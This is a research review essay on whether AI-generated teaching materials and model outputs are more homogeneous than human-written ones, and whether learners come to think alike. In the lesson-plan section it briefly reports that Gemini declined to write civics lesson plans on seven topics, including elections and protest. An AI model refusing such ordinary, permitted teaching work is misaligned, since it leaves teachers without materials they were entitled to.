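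Hong and Page also proved a theorem, but Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it is almost trivial. Its assumptions imply that no solver can always find the best answer alone, and that all the different solvers together always can. The theorem then in effect compares a group containing every kind of solver with a group of copies of the best solver, and the copies predictably lose. Romaniega (2023) proves in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability beats diversity under different assumptions, which exclude the copies.

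The simulation has survived criticism better than the theorem. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity, but Grim and colleagues found that groups chosen to cover as many step lengths as possible did even better than random ones, which suggests that diversity was responsible.

But the result depends heavily on the problem. On a completely random loop, the best solvers are mostly lucky, and their success doesn't predict how they would do on another loop. When Grim and colleagues made neighboring scores more alike, so that skill carried over from one loop to the next, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than diverse groups. Diverse groups did better again when solvers could have a wider range of step lengths. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports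 that diverse groups had the predicted advantage when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved a statistical problem.

Hong and Page also assume that all the solvers agree on which of two answers is better. That may be reasonable for designing an engine. But historians who disagree about why war broke out in 1914 partly disagree about what makes one explanation better than another, so the result doesn't easily apply to them.

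### What copying does to a majority

The effect of copying is easier to see in a vote. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each is right with probability 60%, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. So the majority is right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, although each person is as accurate as before.

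Even occasional copying makes the majority much less reliable. If each person has a 20% chance of copying the same source and otherwise decides independently, the majority is right only about 74% of the time.

This example applies a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that voters are right more often than not. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and copying a single source would be an improvement. The second is that voters are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Pupils with different textbooks are not independent if the textbooks rely on the same historians. The 98% is therefore higher than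 ordinary teaching achieves, so the drop to 60% overstates what a school system would lose by switching to one AI model.

A shared source may also be much more accurate than the people who copy it. If the source is right 90% of the time and everyone copies it, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, while the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. This is clearly better for someone deciding whether to take antibiotics, but worse for an electorate, at least if voters would otherwise have been independent. Schools care about both individual and majority accuracy, but they mostly test whether each pupil is right.

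People can also influence each other without making the group less accurate. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes an experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in which people made a difficult estimate. Opinions became less varied in both centralized and decentralized networks, but tended to move away from the truth in centralized networks and towards it in decentralized ones.

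### Conclusions, reasons and wording

Pupils can agree on a conclusion and still have different reasons for it. Suppose twelve pupils all think people should eat less meat, four because of animal suffering, four because of climate change and four because of their health. If farmers found a way to raise cattle with almost no greenhouse gas emissions, only four pupils would need to reconsider. If all twelve had learned only the climate argument, the whole class might change its mind. A survey of only their conclusions would show no difference between the two classes.

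Pupils who have the same reasons can also reach different conclusions. A class that learns the same three causes of the First World War may disagree about which mattered most. A model-written page that gives five arguments about eating meat may leave each pupil with more reasons than she would otherwise have, even though everyone has the same five.

Shared wording matters less in itself, since thirty essays can all mention "a complex web of alliances" and blame different countries. But some phrases imply a conclusion. "Europe slid into war" suggests that nobody chose the war, unlike "Germany went to war". A pupil who only reads the first phrasing may come to believe that nobody was responsible, without having considered the question.

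## Whether model-written materials are more alike than human-written ones

Researchers who compare texts from AI models with texts from different people usually find that the models' texts are more alike. The size of the difference depends a good deal on the measure, and only a few of these comparisons use teaching materials. The most detailed study of AI lesson plans didn't measure similarity.

### Two measures of variety

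Suppose we collect thirty handouts on the outbreak of war in 1914 and want to know how varied they are. One method uses an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The average over all pairs of handouts is

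average similarity = Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

where eᵢ is the list for handout i, n is the number of handouts, and the sum runs over every pair. Thirty handouts make 435 pairs.

The other method sorts the handouts by content first, for example by which cause of the war each one emphasizes. The effective number of framings is then

exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of handouts with each framing. If five framings are equally common, the result is exactly 5, and it falls towards 1 as one framing takes over.

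If the teachers' own handouts split 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% over five framings, then −Σ p ln p is about 1.54, and the effective number of framings is e^1.54, or about 4.7. If a model's handouts split 80%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the sum is about 0.74 and the effective number is about 2.1. A count of the framings would not show this difference, because all five appear in both sets.

Here one framing has 80% of the handouts, though an effective number of 2.1 can suggest two competing framings. Two randomly chosen handouts would share a framing about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if two framings were equally common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with 750 metaphors about time collected from 15 models. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, yet 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.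 Some models had listed several metaphors in one answer, which added many rare ones to the count. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. It is therefore best to report the share of the most common framing as well.

The effective number also depends on the size of the sample. Ten handouts can't show more than ten framings, however varied their source. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sample of a given size misses more from a varied source than from a uniform one, which makes the two look closer in variety than they are. The paper corrects for this by estimating how much of each source's output a sample covers, then trimming the samples until the coverage is equal.

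The number of framings also depends on what we count as different. If we merge "the alliance system" and "the arms race" into "rivalry between the great powers", the number falls even though the handouts haven't changed. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context. For teaching materials, the most important differences are probably those that would lead pupils to believe different things.

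Embeddings avoid the sorting but have a worse problem, which is that two answers to the same request score as similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A handout that blames Germany and one that blames Russia would presumably also score as similar, since they mention the same countries, dates and treaties. The opposite mistake is also possible, since changing the names and numbers in a math problem lowers its similarity score with the original even though pupils still have to do the same thing.

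### Open-ended answers from models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. One test was to list up to ten uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. Another was to write a chain of words, each suggested by the one before. The third was to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

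The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on the uses and the unrelated words, and slightly lower on the word chains. But the models' answers were much more alike than people's were. Wenger and Kenett measured the distance between answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For lists of uses, the average distance was 0.74 between two people and 0.46 between two models. The gap was smaller for the unrelated words, at 0.82 for people and 0.67 for models. This comparison used only seven of the 22 models, each from a different developer, to avoid counting models from one company as independent. Models also tend to write in a similar style, so the researchers repeated the test with one-word uses only. The distances were then 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models, which suggests that style explains part of the gap but not all of it.

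These models date from 2024. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, made a more famous claim after comparing more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real users. It reported that answers to the same request were often nearly interchangeable, even when they came from different companies' models. In its leading example, metaphors about time fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

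Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the original answers and found one dominant metaphor for time, the river, and a long tail of rare ones, with weaving at only 3.3%. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, when 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas also pass that threshold. Some convergence remained after this correction, since ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the threshold two to three times as often. But *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison, and people have called time a river since Heraclitus, so their answers might converge too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that most came from a chatbot.

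*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures similarity without embeddings by asking for a single word. It gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that request. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates who had answered similar questions around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. In the 14 categories with full data, counting one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

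This is the clearest evidence that models' answers are more uniform than people's, although naming a tree is very different from explaining a war. Parikh found one large exception. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. People who share a country also share some defaults, so teachers in one school system may well have more in common than a random sample of authors.

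It isn't clear whether models' answers are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the everyday-objects test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, so some of the larger fall could come from more similar formatting. Parikh found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones.

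Wright and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. For most model families, the effective number of claims rose with newer versions. Both results can be true because Patel and colleagues compared different companies' models on the same request, while Wright and colleagues measured how much one model's claims vary across many requests. Each company's model could be making a wider range of claims while those ranges become more alike across companies.

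GPT-5, the most varied model in Wright and colleagues' study, produced an effective number of about 2,600 distinct claims per topic, compared with 3,100 for the top 40 Google results. This is a demanding comparison for schools, since few pupils read forty web pages on one topic. A textbook that presents only one framing has an effective number of framings of 1, so replacing it with a model whose handouts have an effective number of 2.1 would make the materials more varied. The worry about uniform texts makes more sense where teachers used to write or choose their own.

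### Why different models give similar answers

Sampling at random from a model's probabilities doesn't by itself reduce variety. If 30% of the relevant texts emphasize the alliance system, a model that matched those texts perfectly would emphasize it in 30% of its handouts. For the handouts to be less varied than the texts, something has to make the likely answers even more likely.

The sampling software is one thing that does this. Many systems drop the least likely words before drawing one, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favor the likely ones. In the simplest case, where each framing is a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The split of 30/25/20/15/10 then becomes roughly 40/28/18/10/4, and the effective number of framings falls from 4.7 to about 4.0.

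Training on human preferences can have a much larger effect. In the standard method, the probability that training aims for is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose raters find the alliance explanation a little more satisfying, perhaps because it is the one they remember from school, so that it scores one point more than the others. With β = 0.5, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 30% to 76%. The effective number of framings falls to 2.4. None of the raters wanted uniform handouts, and each may have judged every pair fairly. According to Parikh, *Artificial Hivemind* also found that AI raters and scoring models favor the most common answers.

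Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that most of the convergence appears before preference training, which until recently looked like the main explanation. It appears when developers train a model on examples of instructions and good answers. The researchers took four open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training, and collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests. The answers were already very similar after the instruction stage, and preference training made them only a little more so.

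Parikh's data are consistent with this. One open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the most common answer 23% of the time before instruction training, 54% after it and 57% at the end of training. Some of that increase comes from learning to answer questions. But even before instruction training, the models ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

To find out whether instruction training creates a model's favorite answers or only brings them out, Fortier and colleagues trained a model on about 950 ordinary examples plus a few dozen metaphors. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It began using the sandwich comparison only after the training data included five to seven copies of it. In contrast, a single example of a comparison the model already favored made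 that comparison much more common. The favorites therefore seem to come from the first stage of training, on ordinary text, and later stages strengthen them.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answers models favor. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in English, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables in Parikh's census. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues can fully explain why models favor certain answers.

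Different companies' models probably share favorites because they learn from much of the same text. Wenger says in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) that most models use huge collections of internet data, so in practice they are "all trained on roughly the same data". Some companies also train models on the output of other models, which would make them even more alike. No one has tested these explanations on the leading commercial models, whose training data are secret.

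### Math problems and comments on essays

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on teaching materials. It compares six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with people on two tasks, one in math and one in writing. The human material was 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a well-regarded American curriculum, and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on pupils' essays. The researchers removed unusable material, such as problems with no solution, from both the model and human sets.

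All six models produced more uniform material than the people did. The average similarity of math problems within a unit was 0.35 for the curriculum and 0.49 to 0.74 for the models. For the comments, it was 0.25 for the teachers and 0.31 to 0.37 for the models. The models' material remained more uniform than the people's when neutral labels replaced names, numbers and quotations.

Tan and colleagues also sorted the material by what it asks pupils to do, which says more about teaching than similarity scores can.

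| What the material asks for or contains | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Essay comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Essay comments that ask for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Essay comments that supply a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Essay comments phrased as commands | 47% | 73% |

Problems that ask pupils to find a mistake in someone's reasoning and problems that ask them to match an equation to its graph each made up less than 1% of the models' output. In most cases, the models produced more of what was common in the human material and less of what was rare.

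The math comparison is a little unfair to the models. The curriculum writers wrote problems for many different lessons in a unit and presumably knew what the other problems were, while each model received only a summary of the unit and wrote one problem at a time without seeing the rest. The essay comments make a better comparison because the teachers and the models responded to the same essays. The gap in similarity was smaller there but still present, and the teachers and models differed greatly in the kinds of comments they made.

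Both tasks are mostly about skills. Too many computation problems may lead a pupil to think that math is all computation, which would be a kind of distorted belief, but these results don't show whether models' accounts of an open question are more uniform than teachers'.

### What studies of lesson plans found

For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024 for lesson plans on the 53 topics in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics standards. They requested two plans per topic from each chatbot, one ordinary and one "highly interactive", and received 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. Gemini declined to write plans for seven of the topics, including ones on elections and political protest. Google had reportedly restricted Gemini's answers about elections at the time.

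The researchers labeled each activity with a level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. About 45% of the activities asked pupils only to remember, 21% to understand and 24% to apply. The remaining 10% were at the three higher levels: analyzing, evaluating and creating. Asking for a highly interactive plan reduced the share of Gemini's activities at the lowest level from 61% to 43% but didn't produce more at the higher levels. Gemini put many of its more demanding ideas into optional extension work, where 85% of activities were at the higher levels, compared with 9% during class time.

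Only 6% of activities included any multicultural content, which the researchers defined as the history and experiences of groups such as women, Black Americans and people with disabilities. Nearly all of those activities added a person or event without asking pupils to see it from that group's point of view. ChatGPT's plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act.

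The 90% figure depends partly on counting "apply" as lower-order thinking, a level that included mock protests and debates in which the teacher assigned the sides. If "apply" counts as higher-order, the higher-order share rises from 10% to 34%. The researchers didn't score any teachers' plans the same way. They do cite earlier work in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level, and they mention similar complaints about the lesson plans that teachers sell each other online. The study gives reasons to improve the chatbots' plans, but it doesn't show whether pupils would have had better lessons without them.

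The study provides even less evidence about uniformity, because the researchers scored each plan's content and not its similarity to the others. The effective number of Bloom levels across all the activities works out to about 3.9 out of a possible 6, but this is hard to interpret without a figure for teachers. Some details do hint at uniformity. The three chatbots used nearly the same structure for every topic, with an introduction, about four activities, a conclusion and usually an assessment. In 15 different plans, Gemini suggested that pupils invent and analyze their own hypothetical scenario.

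Other studies of lesson plans mostly have the same limits. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, examined 90 plans from commercial lesson-plan generators. Most put the teacher at the center and gave pupils little chance to make choices, set goals or take part in real discussion. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes Baytak's analysis of 18 plans from ChatGPT and Gemini, in which the suggested technology was limited to things like a "whiteboard or projector". It also cites Lee and Zhai's finding that trainee teachers' AI-assisted plans matched the curriculum only partly and needed adapting to the local classroom.

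*GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) summarizes a music education study in which Cooper found that teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but still rated the human plans higher for quality. A teacher may notice that a generic plan is less specific than a colleague's without recognizing that a chatbot wrote it.

Most of these plans come from older models, and today's might do better. But the much newer models in Tan and colleagues' study were still strongly biased toward routine tasks, which is some reason for caution.

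### Ways to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for variety. Tan and colleagues tried two prompts that each requested 20 responses at once. One also asked for responses that "represent diverse instructional values", and with this prompt the similarity of Gemini's math problems fell from 0.54 to 0.34, about the same as for the curriculum's problems. But across all the models, the two prompts reduced the share of computation problems only from 81% to 64%, and the models still wrote hardly any problems about analyzing reasoning or connecting representations. Much of the new variety came from different numbers.

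If every teacher gets the same worksheet of 20 varied problems, their classes all see the same material. The average similarity between problems can look low in that case, because most pairs in the pool are still different. To find out whether classes get different materials, researchers would need to compare whole worksheets from separate conversations.

Asking for originality has similar limits. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the classifiable answers, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of just a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian". Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and offered them $200 for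 the best score. The average distance between the models' lists of uses rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. Dolan reports that raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but soon turned them into gibberish.

Using several models seems to add less variety than one might expect. In Wenger and Kenett's tests, answers from five versions of Meta's Llama differed about as much as answers from the seven models from different companies, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445. Parikh found that when a model doesn't give the most common answer, it often gives the same alternative as other models. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Different models may still make different factual mistakes, which can be a reason to use more than one.

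Giving the model varied sources looks more promising. When Wright and colleagues supplied models with passages from web pages, the effective number of claims per topic rose by about 660, from about 940. The increase was largest for countries with more varied search results. A history teacher could do something similar by pasting in extracts from Fischer and Clark, who disagree about Germany's responsibility for the war, and asking for a page based on both. This would add variety across schools only if teachers chose different extracts, but even if every school used the same page, it would contain the disagreement.

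Developers could also train models differently. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on the human math problems and essay comments. Their output became more varied in wording and meaning, but computing and constructing still made up 96% of the math problems, and quality sometimes suffered. In one case, only 76% of the problems had a solution. Another method, which Tan and colleagues describe but did not test, rewards rare answers and penalizes common ones, and its developers report more varied creative writing. Parikh's census gives some reason to think training can make a real difference, because two DeepSeek models built from the same original model differed greatly in how conventional their answers were, though the less conventional model lost some of its variety when Parikh lowered the temperature.

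### Whether teachers ask for variety

Trust and colleagues informally asked ten local history teachers what they would type to get a lesson plan from a chatbot. Most wrote a single broad request, three added more specific requirements such as primary sources, and only two said they would then ask the chatbot to revise the plan. Ten teachers are far too few to generalize from, and their answers date from 2024, but the answers fit with the fact that few American teachers have had formal guidance on using AI.

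Teachers may nevertheless create some variety without trying to, because they word their requests differently, teach different year groups and delete the parts they don't like. Most studies of similarity send every model the same request and leave the answer unedited, so they probably overstate how alike the handouts in thirty real classrooms would be. A study that collected those handouts and the ones the same teachers used before would be more informative than another test of metaphors.

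Companies could also add a request for variety to the hidden instructions in their products. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is cheap and needs no effort from users. But if a product sends the same instruction for every teacher, thousands of classes may receive the same unusual explanation of the war.

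## Whether learners come to think more alike

People who write or brainstorm with an AI model produce somewhat more similar work than people who do so alone. There is much less evidence on whether people who learn from a model's text come to hold more similar beliefs, which is the relevant question for a class that shares a handout.

### Creative work with a model's help

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared the ideas, designs or texts of people who used generative AI with those of people who didn't. Work within the AI group was more alike, by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334), according to the conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity follows a bell curve, a typical piece from the AI group resembles the rest of its group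 more closely than about 63% of pieces from the other group resemble the rest of theirs.

Since 61 results came from only 19 studies, many of them describe the same people. De Rooij and Biskjaer allow for this with a three-level model, which in its usual form is

dᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is result i from study j, μ is the average effect, uⱼ is how far study j as a whole departs from that average, vᵢⱼ is how far one result departs from the others in its study, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. Without the u term, a study that measured similarity in ten ways would count almost like ten studies. The effect held up in the paper's sensitivity analyses, and publication bias does not seem to explain it.

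The size of the effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that it was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and smaller when they listed creative uses for an object such as a paperclip. Most school assignments are more like the transportation problem. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but only a few studies made such comparisons.

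All these studies compared people using AI with people working without it, but a pupil who doesn't use a chatbot usually has a textbook. Psychologists have long known that seeing examples narrows the ideas people have afterwards, and de Rooij and Biskjaer think their result resembles this effect on a larger scale. A textbook's examples presumably narrow pupils' ideas too, and every pupil in the class sees the same ones. A class that switched from a shared textbook to a chatbot would therefore probably lose less variety than the meta-analysis suggests.

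### Better stories that resemble each other

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. By random assignment, 95 people wrote without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Those with access to GPT-4 could not copy and paste the ideas or choose the wording of the request. About 88% of them asked for at least one idea.

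Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, which here meant roughly how publishable the story was, by 9.0%. Access to one idea had smaller effects. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, while those who had done badly on an earlier creativity test gained the most. Access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written these weaker writers' stories were by up to 27%.

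Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised average similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point gap between the most and least typical stories by people without AI. Offering more ideas did little to restore variety, perhaps because people with access to five asked for only 2.6 on average.

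Each writer had a good reason to use the ideas, even though the stories as a whole became less varied. A teacher who grades essays one at a time would face a similar problem, since each essay might be better than it would have been, and the teacher couldn't tell from a single essay that it resembled the others.

This seems to happen with real essays too. *Creative link between words and ideas weakening AI era* compares personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later statements used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays. Raters still found them more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary. Many things besides AI changed after 2022, but three controlled experiments in the same project found that using AI produces this pattern.

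### Indian writers and American phrasing

Average similarity doesn't show whose style writers are moving towards. Researchers at Cornell University asked Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as their favorite food or festival, and gave some of them an autocomplete tool that ran on ChatGPT. 刘 (2026) reports in *AI与人* that the tool made writing more alike within each country and made the Indians' phrasing more like the Americans'. Descriptions of festivals such as Diwali became generic.

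Both groups lost some variety, but the Indian writers also moved towards another culture's way of writing. If a model's explanations do the same, pupils in India could get a less familiar account of their own festivals than a local textbook would give, while American pupils might notice nothing odd. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. A person who accepts a bland phrase about Diwali still knows how her family celebrates it. Autocomplete also offers words in the middle of a sentence, when accepting them is easiest, whereas a pupil has to remember a handout's phrasing to reuse it.

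### Whether the similarity lasts

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using a model. If they don't, schools could address the problem by having pupils do some of their work without one. For a week, 61 college students did two creative tasks a day. They listed uses for an everyday object in three minutes and thought of new features for a product such as VR glasses. On days two to six, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT, while the other 30 worked alone all week. On day 30, all of them listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

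The table gives the average cosine similarity of the students' lists of uses.

| When | Worked alone | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before anyone used it | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, without it | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, without it | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT made the students' ideas more creative while they had it, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by day 7. On day 30, the ideas of the students who had used it were still more alike, though the effect was a little under half as large as during the five days. This paper's follow-up was on day 30, although the finding is sometimes reported as being about people's answers two months later.

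The random assignment and the nearly equal scores on day 1 are strengths. But the evidence for a lasting effect is weak, partly because the day 30 result depends on one object and 61 people. The 31 students in the ChatGPT group make 465 pairs, and each student belongs to 30 of them, so a few people with ordinary ideas about sponges can raise the average. Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.001 or less but don't say whether the test accounted for this overlap. If it treated the pairs as independent, the result is much less certain than it looks.

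The gap was also twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is strange because one would expect a habit to fade. The students may have gone on using ChatGPT during those weeks, or even during the follow-up survey, and the paper reports no check on either. On another measure, which maps the ideas and compares how much of the map each group covers, the groups did not differ on day 7, but the ChatGPT group showed less variety on day 30, though all these differences could be due to chance.

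De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at the few studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI. As Dolan reports, the similarity seemed to carry over to the new task, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. It seems plausible that people remember some examples for a while, but no one knows whether those examples would still influence them at the end of a school year, after hundreds of other lessons.

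### Learning from a summary or from links

In these experiments, people used a model to make something. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) comes closer to the situation of a pupil reading a model-written text. Its seven online and laboratory experiments had 10,462 participants in total. People learned about a topic either from a language model's summaries or through ordinary web search, and then wrote advice about it.

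In the first experiment, more than 1,100 people researched vegetable gardening with either ChatGPT or Google, according to Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research*. Those who used Google wrote longer advice, with more facts and more distinctive phrasing. People who used a language model put less time and effort into their research. In a further test, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found advice from people who had used a model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

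News reports that call the model users' advice "less original" are therefore describing what people wrote, and in the gardening experiment largely how they worded it. Two people can both tell a friend to water tomatoes in the morning but use quite different words. They can also both write "make sure your plants get enough sun and water" because they are in a hurry, even though one of them knows a lot about soil.

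People who search the web could give more varied advice just because they open different pages. Melumad and Yun therefore tested summaries and search results that contained the same core facts. The difference remained, and people still ended up with shallower knowledge from the summary. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the fact that people using links have to find the relevant parts, compare them and put them together, while a summary presents them already combined.

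The experiments have some limits. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the early ones involved hypothetical advice to a friend, although later ones found the same result for topics that mattered to the participants. The participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice. A pupil preparing for an exam has more reason to think about what she reads, which might reduce the difference.

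For teaching materials, however, these limits matter less than the choice of comparison. If a summary leaves people with shallow knowledge because someone else has done the synthesis, a textbook page or a teacher's handout should have the same problem. Melumad and Yun's results are a good reason not to replace a research project with a page from a chatbot, but they give much less reason to worry about replacing a textbook page or handout with one.

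Other comparisons with web search have had mixed results. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who gathered information with a language model made less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but inquired less deeply. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* describes 13 medical courses in which each group of students answered questions using only ChatGPT, Google, scientific papers or videos. The ChatGPT groups' answers matched the sample solution best, scoring 107 points against 97 for Google and 60 for papers. The ChatGPT and Google groups added the same amount of correct information beyond the sample solution. But the groups could consult their sources while answering, so these scores don't measure how much they learned.

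Answers that match a sample solution more closely will usually also be more alike, which is mostly what the teacher wants in a medical course.

### Remembering more facts

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared one text by a model with one by people, which Melumad and Yun did not do. Readers remembered more from the model's text. In the first experiment, 193 American adults read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when around 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Half read a summary by GPT-4o, and half read a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. A second experiment with about 1,900 people compared GPT-4o's summaries with shortened Wikipedia articles, on the strike and on student protests that began in California in 1968.

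In both experiments, people who read the AI text recalled more facts than people who read the human one (d = 0.48). That would put the average reader of the AI text at about the 68th percentile of readers of the human text. Telling people that a model had written the text made no clear difference. Nearly every social group that Karell and colleagues examined seemed to benefit, although the result for Black participants was uncertain because there were only 115.

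The first experiment gave the model an unfair advantage. The researchers had ChatGPT write five test questions from the experts' blog post, then gave GPT-4o those questions and their answers when asking for its summary. The experts wrote their post without knowing the questions. Karell and colleagues point out that the answers did not all appear at the start of the AI text, but a writer who knows the questions can still make the answers clearer.

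The second experiment was fairer because GPT-4o wrote its summaries before the questions existed. ChatGPT then wrote questions that a reader could answer from any of the texts, and the researchers checked them and chose three. The AI summaries may still have had some advantage, because the texts for each event were one Wikipedia article and three AI summaries (one neutral, one liberal and one conservative), and the questions may have favored facts that a model tends to emphasize. But the effect was just as large without the answers in the prompt, which suggests that the model's writing did help. Its sentences tended to be shorter, and it scored better on standard measures of readability.

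The liberal and conservative summaries also led to better recall than Wikipedia did, so a good quiz score doesn't show that a text was fair. A separate test is needed to find out whether a slanted history summary changes readers' opinions.

Better recall also tends to make people agree more, at least once most of them know the answer. This homogenization has no obvious downside on a settled question, such as when the strike began.

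### Why people can remember more and understand less

Karell and colleagues' result is compatible with Melumad and Yun's. Karell and colleagues asked people for specific facts straight after they had read a text, while Melumad and Yun asked people to use what they had learned to advise someone. A clear, short page prepares people well to recall facts. It may prepare them less well to give advice, because that requires judging which facts matter and how they fit together, and people who have already done some of this while searching will find it easier.

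For example, a pupil who spends half an hour on one tidy page about the outbreak of war in 1914 may remember the date of the assassination at Sarajevo and the members of each alliance. Another who spends the same time on three websites may forget the date but notice conflicting accounts of Germany's role, and wonder why they differ. The first pupil would probably do better on a quiz, and the second on an essay about who was to blame for the war.

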